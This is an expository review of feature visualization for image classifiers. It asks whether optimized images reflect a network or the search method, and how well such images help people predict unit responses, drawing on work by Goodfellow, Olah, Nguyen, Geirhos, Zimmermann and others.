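Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but their definition refers only to a limit on the size of a perturbation, so a feature can be non-robust and still visible to people. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a network classify a dog as an aeroplane. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack may make the picture slightly bluer. People can see blue and know that it goes with aeroplanes, but they can't see such a small change, and they wouldn't call the dog an aeroplane if they could.

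Goh's measurement suggests that some of what a network learns from the random-label set is familiar patterns at a contrast too low for people to notice. The shifted-label result needs another explanation, because there the faint pattern has to outweigh a full-strength one that points to another class. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers an intermediate hypothesis, that non-robust features respond to small patterns that have no meaning of their own but usually occur with larger patterns people recognize. An attack would change the small pattern and leave the larger one alone. If this is right, a noise-like visualization could be accurate and still omit the larger pattern that would help a person make sense of it.

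Most of the evidence from human participants concerns images unlike those in the shifted-label set. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels well above chance for images made in two ways, and discusses whether the features behind such labels are real aspects of the world. But Dujmović and colleagues showed that agreement on evolved images can be above chance and still weak. The evolved images also had bold shapes and colours, unlike the perturbations in the shifted-label set.

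## Whether the recognizable content comes from the network or from the search

Evolved fooling images have bold, regular shapes, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune interpreted as features that AlexNet had learned. In an appendix to their paper on the linear explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the shapes come from the evolutionary search, since an image with no shapes can also get a confident label. The objection matters for every optimized visualization, because each one depends on both a network and a search method.

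### Random noise and one-step fooling images

Goodfellow and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%. Besides the maxout and radial basis function networks already described, they tested three other classifiers, one of them on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 noise images.

| Classifier | Trained on | Errors on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
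| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The networks tend to give noise the same few labels. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its errors as 5 and none as 8, and the CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its errors as frog and none as airplane. The evolutionary search produced fooling images for classes chosen in advance, which noise alone doesn't do. To target a class, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a noise image by a single gradient step in the direction that raises the probability of that class. On CIFAR-10 the first attempt succeeded every time for frog and truck, 24.7%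 of the time for airplane, and 75.3% of the time on average. After a failure, one can try again with new noise. They concluded that thousands of generations of evolution were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet.

These tests show that a network can be confident without any visible structure in the image, although they used only ten classes, and Goodfellow and colleagues expected the one-step method to do worse with more. They don't show that the structure in the evolved images carries no information about the network. The pattern-producing networks that drew those images favour symmetry and repetition whatever the class, but they contain no information about starfish or baseballs. Only the network's confidence differed from class to class in the search, so the orange in the starfish image and the red stitching in the baseball image must be there because AlexNet responded to them. The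 search therefore limits the kinds of pattern that can appear, and the network's confidence determines which of them are kept.

### Keeping the search near natural images

Researchers who make visualizations agreed that an unconstrained search ends in noise, and their answer was to change the search. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, observed that the perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues are structured, fine-grained noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. If the aim is to learn how a network handles photographs, one can restrict the search to images that resemble photographs. Most later methods do this by keeping the objective of Simonyan and colleagues and changing the penalty. They maximize

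a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the activation or class score for image x, and R(x), which was the squared norm in 2013, measures how unnatural the image is.

Mahendran and Vedaldi were looking for something slightly different. They took a photograph, recorded the activations of one layer, and searched from random noise for an image that produced the same activations. They also used two penalties. One was the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps all values within a normal range because doubling a value makes it cost 64 times as much. The other was total variation:

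R(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^{β/2}

The sum runs over all pixels, and each term compares a pixel with its neighbours to the right and below. The exponent β affects which images get a low penalty. Suppose the brightness rises by 1 along a row of pixels. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ten steps together, and this pushes the search toward gradual changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in the image, because pooling layers pass on only some positions. With β = 2 the spikes disappeared, but the edges looked washed out.

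They justified the penalties by saying that a network trained to classify may discard much of the fine statistical detail of an image, and that the penalties, acting as a prior, can partly restore it. Some of what makes their reconstructions look natural is therefore deliberately added by the penalties rather than recovered from the network. From the 1,000 class scores for one photograph, they reconstructed five different images, all of which get practically the same scores from the network.

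Jason Yosinski and his colleagues took the idea further in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they modified the image after every gradient step, in four ways:

- They shrank all pixel values slightly, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate.
- They blurred the image every few steps, which removes fine patterns.
- They set the faintest pixels to zero, because otherwise every pixel shifts a little to help the activation and the background fills with pattern.
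- They set to zero the pixels that contributed least to the activation, which they estimated by multiplying each pixel value by its gradient.

Yosinski et al. (2015) tried 300 random combinations of search settings and kept four that complemented each other. Their images of the "gorilla" class vary with the settings. Some have fine detail and others only broad shapes, and some fill the frame while others show sparse outlines. The network and the class are the same throughout, so these differences come from the search, and whatever gorilla-like content the images share is much more likely to come from the network.

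Yosinski and colleagues thought earlier images had been hard to recognize because the priors were too weak. If the score stands for the probability of the class given the image, and the penalty for the probability of the image itself, a search that uses both should find images typical of the class. In their beetle images, the structure extends over more than 100 pixels. They inferred that the network had learned something about the arrangement of an object as well as its texture, "not only the jaguar's spots, but to some extent also its four legs". The inference is reasonable because priors such as blurring and pixel clipping impose no relation between distant parts of an image, so they are too simple to supply the arrangement.

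The same reasoning applies to an example from Google's research blog. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from noise and changed it towards a class such as "banana". This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. When they did the same for "dumbbell", they got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, and suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A rule about neighbouring pixels contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network. The example shows that a visualization can reveal a fault that a test score would not, but it doesn't show how much the arms matter to the score.

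The starting image can also add content. In the same post, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from photographs and amplified whatever a layer responded to. Horizons filled with towers, and leaves turned into birds and insects. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) started from averages of real photographs so that the search would find different aspects of a class. If an aspect is already faintly present in the starting image, finding it in the result is weaker evidence about the network.

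### How each constraint changes the image

By 2017, researchers had tried many constraints. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, arranged them on a scale from none at all, which produces adversarial patterns, to looking only at real photographs. Between these ends they distinguished three families:

- Frequency penalties, such as total variation and blurring, suppress fine patterns. They also suppress real edges.
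- Transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can raise the activation. Olah and colleagues shifted images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%.
- Learned priors use a model trained on photographs to keep the search among realistic images.

A hypothetical unit shows what each of these does. Its activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, and we consider only images made of two kinds of vertical stripes. Fine stripes alternate between light and dark at every pixel, and coarse stripes brighten and darken smoothly over 32 pixels. The activation is 3f + c, where f and c are the root-mean-square contrasts of the fine and coarse stripes, so the unit responds three times as strongly to fine stripes as to coarse ones of the same contrast.

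With a penalty on squared pixel values, the search maximizes 3f + c − λ(f² + c²), where f and c are the contrasts of the fine and coarse stripes. The solution is f = 3/(2λ) and c = 1/(2λ), so the fine stripes have three times the contrast, as they should given their weight in 3f + c. With total variation and β = 2, the penalty becomes λ(4f² + 0.038c²), because neighbouring pixels differ much more in the fine pattern than in the coarse one. The solution is now f = 0.375/λ and c of about 13/λ, so the image is almost entirely coarse stripes.

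Random shifts of up to four pixels either way have a milder effect. A one-pixel shift turns the fine stripes into their negative, so the average activation over all the shifts is only 0.33f + 0.88c. Finally, suppose a generator trained on photographs can draw coarse stripes only inside a frame of the same contrast, and can't draw fine stripes at all. The frame doesn't affect the unit's activation. The table shows the contrast of each element in the final image, with the strongest set to 1.

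| Constraint on the search | Fine stripes | Coarse stripes | Frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on pixel values | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Penalty on differences between neighbours | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty on pixel values, with random shifts | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| Generator that draws only framed coarse stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The unit is the same in every row. The frequency penalty removes something to which the unit responds strongly, so a person who saw only the second image would correctly conclude that the unit responds to coarse stripes but would miss most of what drives it. The generator also adds something that the unit ignores. An image made with a weak prior is mostly noise, but a strong prior may supply the object itself. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that learned priors can have this latter problem.

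Even methods that don't look like priors can affect the image. When Olah and colleagues added a term that pushes several visualizations of one unit to differ, unrelated features such as eyes sometimes appeared. They also found that searching over the strengths of wave patterns, rescaled so that coarse and fine waves have equal energy, gave much better images than searching over pixels for the same objective. They couldn't tell whether this sped up the search or led it to different images. Activations kept rising as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not reached a maximum, and the image it ends on depends partly on the search method.

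The essay *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) draws a sceptical conclusion from this, arguing that a constraint is already an interpretation, applied before anyone looks at the picture, because without one the picture would mean nothing to a person. That is correct, but some constraints assume more than others. A model trained on photographs of dumbbells, used as the constraint, might add an arm to a dumbbell, which a smoothness requirement can't do.

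### A generator as the prior

The strongest prior of the period was an entire neural network, the generator used in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016). It turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. It was trained to make each reconstruction match the original photograph in both pixels and CaffeNet activations, and look real enough that another network, which was learning to tell reconstructions from photographs, would classify it as a photograph.

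To visualize a unit, they kept both networks fixed and searched for the code y that maximizes

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G(y) is the picture the generator draws from y and a is the unit's activation. The gradient passes from the unit back through the picture and the generator to the code. The search can therefore reach only pictures that the generator can draw. They also kept every number in the code within the range that real photographs produce, which improved the images considerably.

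The results looked far more realistic than any earlier visualizations, and many had a coherent layout, such as a single, centred table lamp. Nguyen and colleagues took this as evidence against the 2014 conclusion, which three of them had helped to reach, that these networks learn small features and often ignore the overall arrangement of an object. Whether it is depends on whether the layout came from CaffeNet or from the generator. There is reason for caution, because they chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was.

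Their main control changed the network and kept the prior. They trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each. The first 1,000 were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 contained altered versions of the same photographs. They cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then visualized the output units with the same generator as before. The pictures for ordinary classes often had normal layouts, colours and sharpness, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail.

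This rules out the possibility that the generator imposes a normal appearance on everything, because the method draws scrambled objects for units that respond to them. But it doesn't show that a unit requires a normal layout whenever its picture has one. These networks had to learn the layout of a candle to tell a candle from a cut-up candle. An ordinary network with 1,000 classes never has to make that distinction and may ignore layout. If it does, the generator would still draw a complete candle, because it has learned to draw complete candles. The control would have to use a network known to ignore layout and show that its pictures lack a normal layout.

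Some classes had odd visualizations, such as blobs of texture or a bus at the edge of the frame. For five of these classes, Nguyen and colleagues moved the photographs that show the object in its standard view into separate classes and retrained the network. The units for the new classes produced standard views, such as an entire school bus. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs showed a standard view, compared with 31% of the table lamp photographs. This suggests that the odd visualizations reflect varied training photographs, though here too the new classes trained the network to pick out the standard view, which the original classes did not.

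Other results also show how much the pictures depend on the generator. They were best when the visualized network was CaffeNet itself, worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for the 50-layer ResNet, although both classify more accurately. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that either the generator fits CaffeNet best or gradients pass less well through deeper networks. The method also drew faces badly, even for hidden units that an older technique had shown to respond to faces, so a generator can hide a feature as well as add one. When they trained a copy of CaffeNet on a tenth of ImageNet, it classified only 20.2% of the validation photographs correctly. Its pictures were worse than those of the fully trained network but still recognizable, so a recognizable picture is weak evidence that a network has learned its classes well.

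Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the picture for "lawn mower" contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. That inference is less safe than the one about dumbbells and arms, because the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers presumably stand on grass. It may therefore draw grass even if the unit responds only to the mower.

### Visualizations of robust networks

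Another test of where the content comes from is to remove the prior and change the network's training instead. A sign that training can affect the content came in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on adversarial examples. The weights of its units, displayed as images, became "significantly more localized and interpretable".

Their analysis of a two-class classifier suggests why. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier uses the weighted sum w · x + b. An attacker who may change every pixel by ε lowers the margin in favour of the correct class to

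y(w · x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. Giving a pixel some weight raises the average margin only if its average brightness differs between the two classes by more than 2ε. With ε = 0.25, the difference must exceed half the range from black to white. Digits have almost no ink in the corners, so any weight there costs more than it brings, and adversarial training pushes it towards zero. What remains is concentrated where the strokes of the two digits differ. The calculation is exact only for a single weighted sum, whereas the weight images came from a maxout network.

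Visualizations of robust networks trained on photographs show a similar change. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that searches on robust networks produce fewer of the fine, noisy patterns. It cites *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2018), *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) and *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). *Sensory Optimization* (2019) reproduces class images from a robust ResNet and calls their resemblance to animals "important and surprising".

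If a search with little or no prior produces a recognizable animal, the animal must come from the network. This is the clearest evidence available for robust networks, but it doesn't extend to ordinary ones, because adversarial training changes what a network uses. In the view of Ilyas and colleagues, robust networks give clearer images because they no longer rely on non-robust features. The image of a robust network's "dog" class is a good guide to that network but may be a poor guide to AlexNet.

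There are also more mundane explanations for the noise. Olah and colleagues trace part of it to pooling and to convolutional layers that skip positions, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient during backpropagation. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that differences in activation size also contribute. In the first layer of the networks they studied, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges 5.4. The next layer may need larger weights to make use of the fine filters, and those weights would exaggerate fine detail when the gradient passes back through them. On either account, some of the noise comes from how the network is built or scaled and need not help it classify photographs. But a robust ResNet also has layers that skip positions, and it still produces recognizable images, so the noise must also depend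 on what the network learns in training.

### Ordinary classifiers with weaker priors

Recent work has returned to ordinarily trained networks and tried to get recognizable images from them without a generator. Fel and colleagues found that Olah and colleagues' method fails on large modern classifiers, however many transformations one adds. For a vision transformer, the method produced images with much more fine detail than photographs have, which Fel and colleagues had not seen with older networks such as LeNet.

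Fel and colleagues' method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases. It also adds noise and shows the classifier a random crop at each step, covering about a quarter of the image on average.

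The magnitudes are the same for all 1000 classes, so whatever makes one image look like a white shark and another like a lamp has to come from the phases, which the search sets by following the classifier's gradient. Six other networks also gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method. Images that exploited something specific to one network would be unlikely to transfer this well.

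Fel and colleagues tested what each part of the method contributes by removing the parts one after another for FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They measured the class scores and used a network's internal activations to measure how far the images were from real photographs of the class.

| Method | Distance from photographs | Class score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACO, complete | 572 | 5.12 |
| Without the random crops | 680 | 8.18 |
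| Without the crops or the noise | 707 | 11.7 |
| Older method | 673 | 3.22 |
| Older method without transformations | 736 | 12.4 |

(The second and third rows also lack a mask that hides unimportant parts of the image, but removing the mask alone hardly changed the score.) With both methods, the images closer to photographs have much lower class scores. Images that look less like the class score more than twice as high, so a MACO image is the best of a restricted set, not the one the classifier responds to most. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and add that images may need to depart from the natural spectrum of wave strengths to reveal a misleading feature.

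They are too generous when they also describe frequency penalties and transformations as faithful on the grounds that these methods depend only on the network under study. Unlike a generator, such methods add no objects, but they affect which of the network's responses appear. The cropping in MACO, for example, favors images in which a quarter of the picture is enough to raise the score. If a white shark appears in several places at once, the crops may be the reason.

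In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) worked mainly with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They searched for an image whose embedding was as close as possible to a text's. They built the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame up to 224 by 224, and changed all the layers at once instead of changing pixels directly. They also shifted the image at random by up to 56 pixels, added noise, and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models.

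The layers change how the search moves but don't exclude any image, because the finest one could produce any picture by itself. The single stretched pixel covers 50,176 positions, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all of them. These add up to a very large step when they point in the same direction, and cancel when they alternate, as they do for noise. Broad patterns therefore grow much faster than fine ones. A similar effect helps to explain why Olah and colleagues got better images by searching over waves.

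Fort and Whitaker show the effect of each ingredient with example images. Changing pixels directly produced an adversarial pattern. Using random shifts, noise and several models produced some structure, and adding the layers made the images look natural. The images had roughly the same balance of broad and fine detail as photographs, although their method, unlike MACO, did not fix this balance. They argue that models trained only to match or classify contain much of what is needed to generate images, as Mordvintsev and colleagues had noted about their bananas in 2015.

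The result is good evidence that the content comes from the model, since nothing in the layers describes a volcano in Iceland. But the researchers' choices also shaped its appearance. They added phrases such as "volumetric lighting" to the target for some images, and a negative weight on "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the search with CLIP from producing the caption as text in the picture. They say that many different images, both noise and natural pictures, match the same embedding, and that their method steers the search toward the natural ones. Gupta and colleagues instead matched OpenCLIP captions with scattered dots on a white page.

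CLIP has also learned about far more than 1000 object classes from its captions, so it may contain visual knowledge that a classifier trained on ImageNet labels lacks. Fort and Whitaker report that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason. The search was the same, so the difference comes from the models. They may have learned less about how things look, or this search may be a poor way to extract what they have learned, as the CaffeNet generator may have been for ResNet.

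## Whether optimized images explain how a network handles photographs

Even if the recognizable content of an optimized image comes from the network, the image shows only the input to which a unit responds most strongly, and ordinary photographs usually produce weaker responses. How well the image explains how the network handles photographs therefore depends on how much the strongest response reveals about the others. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) argues that it reveals very little, and supports this with a set of theorems and an experiment on an unaltered network. Other researchers have tested whether people who study optimized images can predict how a unit will respond to photographs.

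### What a maximum reveals about a function

Suppose x measures how clearly an image shows a dog's ear, from 0 for no ear to 1 for a perfect one, and two units respond only to x. Unit A's activation rises slowly to 0.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then steeply to 1 as x reaches 1. Unit B's activation rises steeply to 0.9 as x goes from 0 to 0.1, then slowly to 1 as x reaches 1.

| Clarity of the ear, x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
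| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |

Activation maximization produces a perfect ear for both unit A and unit B, and a search for the lowest activation produces an image without an ear for both. Yet the units respond very differently to photographs, because most photographed ears fall between these extremes. A half-visible ear barely activates unit A but drives unit B close to its maximum. The search passes through intermediate images, but the final image doesn't show how strongly they activated the unit.

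Geirhos and colleagues turned this into a set of theorems. They treat a visualization as the images with the highest and lowest activations, together with those two activations. A person can then use any rule to predict the activation for every other image. One simple rule always predicts the midpoint of the two activations, so its error is never more than half the difference between them.

For many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee anything better. Take any rule and any function f of such a kind. There is always another function f′ of the same kind that has the same visualization, and for some image the rule's prediction for f′ is wrong by at least

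(f′_max − f′_min) / 2

At x = 0.5 the two units' activations differ by 0.89, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them. The proof uses a pair of functions that differ by the whole range at the midpoint. Geirhos and colleagues also considered the easier task of predicting only whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table shows what a visualization guarantees, given what we already know about the function.

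| What one already knows | Predicting the activation | Telling whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
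| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The same image can maximize two weighted sums, and another can minimize both, even though the sums respond differently to other images. This is surprising because a linear classifier is the one case in which a class image shows exactly what the classifier uses. For example, two units might depend on only two pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1. One unit's activation is the brightness of the first pixel, and the other's is the darkness of the second. An image with a bright first pixel and a dark second one maximizes both activations, and the reverse image minimizes both. When both pixels are bright, the first unit's activation is 1 and the second's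 is 0.

This result depends on searching without a penalty. With the penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, each image would show its unit's weights, so the two units would get different images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty could make prediction reliable for weighted sums. Most visualizations use a penalty or some other constraint, so this row of the table has little bearing on practice. But a deep network has no single list of weights for the penalty to recover, and the rows for neural networks don't have this weakness.

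The theorems describe the worst case. For every unit that a person reads correctly, some other possible unit would mislead them, but the theorems don't indicate which of the two is more likely to result from training. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce. They also say that the argument extends to showing people the photographs that activate a unit most, so the theorems give no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

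### Whether a visualization activates the same units as photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations show any picture while it classifies photographs almost as before. To find out whether unaltered networks have a similar problem, they assumed that a good visualization of "cat" should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. If an optimized image reaches a high "cat" score through quite different units, it doesn't explain how the network recognizes a cat in a photograph.

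They tested the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit's class is known in advance. They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each with the method of Olah and colleagues. They recorded the activations that each image produced in every layer and compared pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the activations have the same rank order in both images and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

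Two baselines set the scale for the correlations. The average correlation between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, counts as 1, and the average correlation between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane, counts as 0. If these averages are 0.30 and 0.20 in some layer, a cat visualization that correlates with cat photographs at 0.22 scores (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20), or 0.2.

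In about the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0. Their activations resembled those of photographs of their own class only about as much as the activations of photographs of an unrelated class did. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the visualizations score low simply because the network never saw anything like them in training. They recomputed the baselines with photographs from two other collections. One has the ImageNet classes but is harder for ImageNet classifiers, and the other contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. A modest change in the kind of image therefore doesn't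 explain the low scores. But Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may be much further from ImageNet than any collection of photographs.

The scores mean less in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours. Two cats share few edges that a cat and an airplane don't, so the two baselines are close together there. Geirhos and colleagues don't object to low-level differences and base their argument on later layers, whose units Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects and more complex concepts.

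The test is also strict because it compares each channel position by position. A visualization that repeats a dog's face across the frame could activate the same channels as a photograph of one dog in the middle, but at different positions, which would lower the correlation. A visualization that left out the lawns and sofas around photographed dogs would also lose some similarity, though it might better show what the "dog" score depends on. These effects make it harder to say how far below 1 a good visualization could score, but they don't easily explain a similarity score near 0, since a picture of dog parts should still resemble dog photographs more than a picture of an airplane does.

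A high score wouldn't prove that a visualization is accurate either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. The test also covers only one network and one visualization method.

### Predicting a unit's response

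If a visualization explains a unit, people who see it should be able to predict the unit's response to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with channels from many layers of GoogLeNet. Participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly. (Earlier experiments with fooling images had asked people to guess a classifier's label instead.)

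Most participants saw reference images for the same channel to help them choose. These were either synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues or the photographs that activated the channel most and least. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. The table gives the share of correct choices, with margins of two standard errors; guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment and reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
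| --- | --- | --- |
| First, nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Second, nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| Second, one strongest only | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

The synthetic images clearly helped, since people without reference images did little better than chance. The photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended as a simple baseline, helped more. People in the first experiment were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. It also mattered little whether the channels were random or mostly ones that Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to interpret.

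The theorems rule out a guarantee that optimized images predict how units respond to photographs, but they don't rule out 82% accuracy. People guessed correctly for most of these units, which suggests that training often produces units whose response to the most extreme photographs can be predicted from the optimized image. Borowski and colleagues chose extreme photographs to find the best performance people could reach, and they warn that the result may not hold for less extreme ones.

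Optimized images mostly don't explain how a network handles photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with crowd workers on nine image models. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units, and 76,000 passed their quality checks. They first tested people on the most extreme photographs. They then repeated the test on two models, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained as part of CLIP, with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These are still unusual, since only about one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more strongly. In this second test, accuracy fell close to chance when the reference images were optimized, and it also fell sharply when they were photographs.

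The two units in the dog's ear example show why this could happen. Both kinds of reference image come from the extremes of a unit's activation, so a person who has seen only those images must guess how the unit responds in between. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether the drop could occur because a unit responded to one thing at its peak and to something else just below it. They looked for separate clusters of strong activations and found a single distribution that tapered off smoothly.

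On the easier task, participants shown photographs were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. Synthetic images were less helpful in every case Zimmermann and colleagues tested. They made none for vision transformers because they found no method they could justify. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, although they had expected larger models and more training data to help.

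Robust networks have more recognizable optimized images, and in this experiment the synthetic images of a robust ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50 or any other model except GoogLeNet. So the clearer pictures do carry more information about how the units respond to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also found that a robust ResNet-50's visualizations exceeded the activations of photographs by less than an ordinary network's do, and that a few of its units responded more strongly to some photograph than to their own visualization. Visualizations whose activations are closer to those of photographs may be a better guide to how units respond to them, though nobody has tested whether this is why people did better. Even for the robust network, photographs helped people far more than synthetic images did.

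The theorems suggest that simpler units should be easier to predict, and Geirhos and colleagues checked this against the human results for 84 units of GoogLeNet. For each unit, they started the search from its 20 most strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. If a unit computed a single weighted sum, the gradient would not change direction. People were more accurate on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps (rank correlation −0.36). How far the whole search strayed from a straight line had no relation to people's accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

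### Separating causes from what accompanies them

Photographs can't separate what a unit responds to from what usually appears with it, such as a dog's eyes from its face. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert expected synthetic images to do better because optimization "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations".

Borowski's task doesn't test this advantage, because a person can succeed by recognizing that both the reference images and one of the two photographs show dogs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. In one copy the square lay where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation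 highest. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If they knew that the unit responds to eyes, for example, they could choose the copy with the eyes uncovered.

The experiment drew on 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, and the analysis included 50 crowd workers for each of five conditions. People saw nine reference images of one kind, or none:

- synthetic images
- the photographs that activate the unit most
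- five such photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit

Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, probably because covering an important part of a picture usually matters to the network too. A rule that always kept the main object uncovered reached 63%, and so did one that covered the part with the least variation in colour and brightness. With synthetic images, people reached 67%. The other three kinds of reference image gave 66% to 67%, with margins of 3 to 5 points. The two researchers did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so inattention can't explain the low scores.

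Synthetic images therefore showed no sign of the special advantage that Olah and colleagues expected. But the task may not be sensitive enough to detect one. The partly blurred photographs gave people more direct information about causes than any synthetic image does, because they showed exactly which patch mattered most, and they didn't help more either. A square of fixed size may cover only part of the important feature, or hide other things with it. The two squares may also have had similar effects on the activation for many of the 18 units, and people tended to do better where the effects differed more.

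Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they recommended combining it with other tools. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects the method because it doesn't give a complete explanation, but it doesn't show that synthetic images add anything to photographs. The condition that mixed the two tested this directly, and people did no better with the mixture than with either kind alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and then checking them by other means.

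Used this way, optimized images can be informative. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared different ways of fitting concept activation vectors, which are combinations of units that researchers fit to a human concept such as "boat". For some vectors, the synthetic images of boats contained water and those of horses contained grass. Less of this background appeared for vectors fitted using outlines of the objects. The photographs that best matched each vector showed the same difference. The synthetic images correctly indicated that some vectors had wrongly learned the background along with the object, though the photographs showed this too.

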